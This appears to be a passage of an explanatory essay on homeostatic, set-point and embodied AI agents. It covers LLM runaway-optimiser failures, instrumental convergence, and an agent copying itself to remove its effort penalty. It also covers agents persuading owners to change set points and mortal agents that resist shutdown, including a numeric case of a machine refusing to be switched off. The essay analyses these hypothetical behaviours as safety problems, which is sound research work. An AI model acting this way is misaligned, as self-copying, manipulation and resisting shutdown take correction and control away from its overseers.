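*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* gives no failure rates, so a reader cannot tell how often to expect a failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta read the logs by hand and published examples, because averages would hide failures that began at different steps and could affect either objective. They add that a model that had started to fail usually did not recover. The February 2026 revision still covers only the same two models, both released in 2024, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

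Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations:

- The models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers instead of looking at the current level.
- They may fall back on an assumption, learned in training, that more reward is always better.
- Their training may have simply added different rewards together, which often makes it good enough to pursue one and neglect the rest.
- A long, repetitive task may push their internal activations into an unusual state, somewhat like stress or boredom in people.

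Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours copying as the explanation, but says it remains unclear why the problem appears only with several objectives. Copying would explain the accelerating run well, because a model trained to predict text could easily continue the series 15, 20, 25, 30. An experimenter could test this by hiding the history and showing only the current levels, which are enough to solve the task. A model that was copying its earlier actions should then recover, while one that assumed more is better should still add too much.

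The set points were in these models' instructions, not built into their goals. The tests therefore show that describing a bounded goal to a system may not produce bounded behaviour, but they don't show how a system with such a goal built in would behave.

### Why a satisfied agent might keep working

Suppose a designer manages to build an agent that wants only to stay in balance. If it can look ahead, it also has a reason to prevent future imbalance. For example, an agent that needs water may want a full tank, a second tank in case the first leaks, and a fence to keep people away from both.

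This is a case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and preventing changes to their goals. A paperclip maximiser seeks resources to make more paperclips, while an agent with a set point may seek them to protect against later disturbances.

An agent might score 1 if it has made exactly 100 items and 0 otherwise. If it has counted them and is 99 per cent sure that there are 100, its expected score is 0.99. A second count that made it 99.9 per cent sure would add 0.009, and a third would add 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent will keep counting if counting doesn't lower its score. It might also build better cameras to check the items, or lock the room so that nobody can add or remove any.

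The set point does make a difference, because no amount of checking can add more than 0.01 to this agent's score. The agent would not give up anything worth more than that to be certain. A maximiser has no such ceiling. But the ceiling restrains the agent only if extreme actions lower its score, and harm to other people does not lower it unless one of the agent's needs covers that harm.

### Effort costs, short horizons and tolerance bands

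An obvious remedy is to penalize effort. If each count carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent counts once more, for a net gain of 0.008, and then stops because the next count would gain only 0.0009 before the penalty.

Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's proposal for its vaguely specified drives, raises a problem with this remedy in a comment on Pihlakas's essay. A lazy agent could rent a server, copy its own program and delete the part that makes effort unpleasant. The copy would work tirelessly to make sure of the paperclips. In the counting example, one more count would lower the score by 0.001 and leave another 0.001 unclaimed, a total loss of 0.002. If the copy could secure the whole 0.01, the agent would do better to make it as long as doing so lowered the score by less than 0.002.

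Pihlakas accepts that this could happen but disputes that making the copy would have almost no downside for the agent. He argues that the original agent would be responsible for what the copy did, and that the copy's fortress might harm the agent's other needs. Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply by pointing out that an agent that wants lunch as well as paperclips can eat while its copy builds the fortress. Other needs would deter the agent only if it predicted that the copy would damage something the agent needed. Pihlakas calls homeostasis necessary for a safe system but does not claim that it is sufficient.

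A short horizon would remove many reasons to stockpile. Suppose a backup battery takes 5 units of effort to install and prevents 0.1 units of shortage per hour. An agent that counts only the next 10 hours would not install the battery, because it would prevent just 1 unit of shortage in that time, while an agent that counts the next 100 hours would install it to prevent 10. Steep discounting has a similar effect. But the agent with the 10-hour horizon would fail to prepare for a storm due in 12 hours, so it would be less useful for any job that needs foresight.

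Another reason Pihlakas gives for a short horizon is that people may change the set points, so there is little sense in planning far ahead for the current ones. Whether the agent accepts such a change depends on how it scores the future. For example, the owner of a heating system with a set point of 20 degrees may be about to change it to 18. If the system scores tomorrow's temperature against today's set point, the change will count as a 2-degree error, and the system has a reason to stop the owner.

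An agent that judges each future state by the set point it has at that time has no reason to protect its current set point, but it may have a reason to seek an easier one. If a room is at 16 degrees, for example, a heating agent could remove the whole error without any heating by persuading the owner to change the set point to 16. Pihlakas says that an agent should neither resist changes to its targets nor cause them, and acknowledges that the details still need work.

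Designers could also add a tolerance band, so that any number of items from 95 to 105 counts as success. The agent will then be surer of success after its first count, but it will still gain something by counting again. To remove that incentive, designers have to apply the band to the agent's confidence as well, so that being 99 per cent sure is enough.

An agent like this has no reason either to lock the room or to leave it unlocked. The length of time the confidence has to last also matters. A 99 per cent chance of staying in balance each day gives only about a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so for a whole year. To be 99 per cent sure of the year, the agent would need to be about 99.997 per cent sure of each day, which could require a lot of tanks and fences. A tolerance band therefore works best with a short horizon, but then it has the same drawback.

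Together, these measures could produce a fairly modest agent, but each has to be part of how the agent evaluates its plans, and a set point alone does not supply any of them.

### Machines with something to lose

The quantities in Pihlakas's proposal could be anything a program can measure. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, go further and propose giving machines a body they have to maintain. They set out a framework for such agents but did not build any.

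The proposed agent is vulnerable, meaning that its surroundings can damage its sensors, its motors or even the program that chooses its actions, and so make it worse at looking after itself. It is also mortal, because it can enter states it can never leave. No experimenter will reset it, whereas most simulated agents that "die" start another episode.

They argue that such an agent, if it is to survive for long in an unpredictable world, should try to keep many options open. They measure this by empowerment, which is roughly how much influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives the formula:

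I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the next state S when the agent's action A is unknown, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. An agent that picks evenly among four open roads at a crossroads has an empowerment of 2 bits. If two are blocked, it has 1 bit. A dead agent has none, because it cannot affect the next state.

Other agents can widen or narrow these options, and Christov-Moore and colleagues think this could lead an agent to care about others. If only one technician can repair a robot, the robot has a reason to keep that technician safe. They also suggest that an agent that is part of its world has no fixed boundary, so it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. An agent that has learned that some damage is permanent should also be wary of drastic actions.

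The robot's reason for protecting the technician would disappear once it learned to repair itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues limit the claim about cooperation to agents that depend on one another enough, but powerful machines may not depend on people for long. The idea that a partner becomes part of the self would avoid this problem, but it is much more speculative. A robot that is wary of permanent damage may not protect others either, since it could burn down someone's house without losing many of its own options.

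Kiefer thinks a simulated body would not be enough for a machine to value anything. In Kiefer's view, the physical activity of the hardware must itself do the thinking, so that the software cannot outlast the machine. Digital agents lack this, which Kiefer connects with reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot turns off its camera so that it registers no mess. But animals' minds depend on their bodies in this way, and animals will still work for saccharin and cocaine, so having a mortal body evidently doesn't stop a creature from pursuing a misleading signal.

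Kiefer's kind of machine would at least make Byrnes's scenario harder, because a lazy agent could not easily copy its own program. For the same reason, its owners could not save a copy before switching it off.

### Agents that feel a partner's hunger

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested when agents with needs of their own will help each other. They based their first simulation on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, could eat or pass food to its Partner, which could do nothing for itself. At each step, a well-fed agent had a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, and the episode ended if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps.

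The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. One knew and cared only about its own energy. Another could also observe whether the Partner was hungry. In the third version, the Partner's need formed part of the Possessor's own drive, although the Possessor could not observe it:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth version had both the observation and the coupling. Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents of each kind.

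Only Possessors with coupled needs learned to keep both agents fed. Possessors that could observe the Partner's hunger but did not share it rarely passed food. Those with coupling alone passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could also observe the Partner passed it more often when the Partner was hungry.

The drive was about 0.05 for a well-fed agent and 3 for a hungry one. Feeding a hungry Partner lowered a coupled Possessor's drive by about 1.5. A well-fed Possessor that passed food instead of eating had a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, which raised its expected drive by about 0.3. Without the coupling, passing food brought only this risk, and Yoshida and Man note that eating is then always the best choice. The result therefore follows almost directly from the reward.

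The same pattern appeared in two simulations with movement. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped Partner. In the other, two agents moved freely around a field, and an accident occasionally left one unable to move. An agent with coupled needs fetched food for the injured one and got it moving again. Accidents happened only while both agents could move, so an agent without coupled needs was safer while its partner could not move.

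In these experiments the simulation gave the agent its partner's level of hunger. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) had the agent infer it instead. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network produced from the agent's energy level. The Possessor knew its own energy level, so it could learn to infer energy levels from its own expressions. It then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expressions.

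| Version of the Possessor (row of five positions) | Average steps before the episode ended |
|---|---|
| Could read the Partner's energy, no coupling | 342 |
| Coupling, with the estimated energy used only in its drive | 2,147 |
| Coupling, and could also read the Partner's energy | 2,812 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and gets no food starves after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors hardly helped. In the coupled versions, agents that had not learned to read expressions did worse but still kept their Partners alive for over 1,000 steps on average. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and could not fully explain it.

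The method relied on both agents expressing hunger in the same way. A machine that judged people by its own expressions could easily misread them and follow a biased signal, as the agents that overate did. It might also make people look well fed instead of feeding them, much as a planner might warm a temperature sensor instead of the room.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the finding about coupling in support of their framework. They also cite a simulation in which an agent that represented a pet's states gave up some of its own freedom of movement to give the pet more. Both results support building others' states into an agent's goals. They do not show that vulnerability leads to care, because the uncoupled Possessors also had needs but let their Partners starve.

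The simulations also did not test mortality fairly. The Partner's death ended the episode for both agents, but the reward came only from changes in drive. A Possessor that had just eaten could earn no further reward, so it lost nothing when the episode ended. An agent that valued its own survival might have learned to feed the Partner to stay alive. A designer could also give a machine with no needs of its own a drive that depended only on people's needs.

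### Switching off a machine that has needs

A machine that has to maintain itself may try to stop people from switching it off. The strength of this incentive depends on how being off affects its score.

| What the machine's score depends on | What happens to the score when it is off | Reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in drive | no more rewards or punishments | none if its needs are met, but some if it is expecting relief |
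| The level of drive, only while it is running | punishments stop | none, and it may even want to be off |
| The level of drive, whether or not it is running | its battery runs down, which counts against it | yes |
| Empowerment | falls to zero | yes, whatever its other needs |

A machine with set points therefore need not resist shutdown or correction, but the mortal agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose would have a strong reason to. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, keeping options open is a means to almost any goal, and their proposal makes it a central drive. They acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They respond that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be more willing to accept correction because it shares people's priorities. However, people resist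 being killed even though they share many priorities with one another. Christov-Moore and colleagues offer no experiment that compares the two kinds of agent.

Kiefer also recognises the concern about self-interested agents, but thinks it is easier to address than the problem of a machine that values nothing, because people already pass on values through means such as education and culture. These methods work slowly and sometimes fail, which matters more if the machine cannot be switched off in the meantime.

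Coupling a machine's needs to its owner's would not necessarily make it agree to be switched off. Suppose being off would add 4 units to the machine's own drive, while refusing would add 2 units to its owner's. If the owner's drive has a weight of 0.5, refusing adds only 1 unit to the machine's total drive, compared with 4 for being off, so the machine refuses. With a weight of 3, refusing would add 6 units, and the machine would comply.

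Even a heavy weight could give the machine a reason to resist being switched off if its owner depended on it. In the food-sharing simulation, switching off the Possessor would leave the Partner to starve, so the more the Possessor's drive depended on the Partner, the more reason it would have to stay on. A care robot might resist for the same reason, and it might be right that its patient still needed help. Pihlakas suggests that people could turn such systems down gradually instead of all at once, which would at least give someone else time to take over the patient's care.
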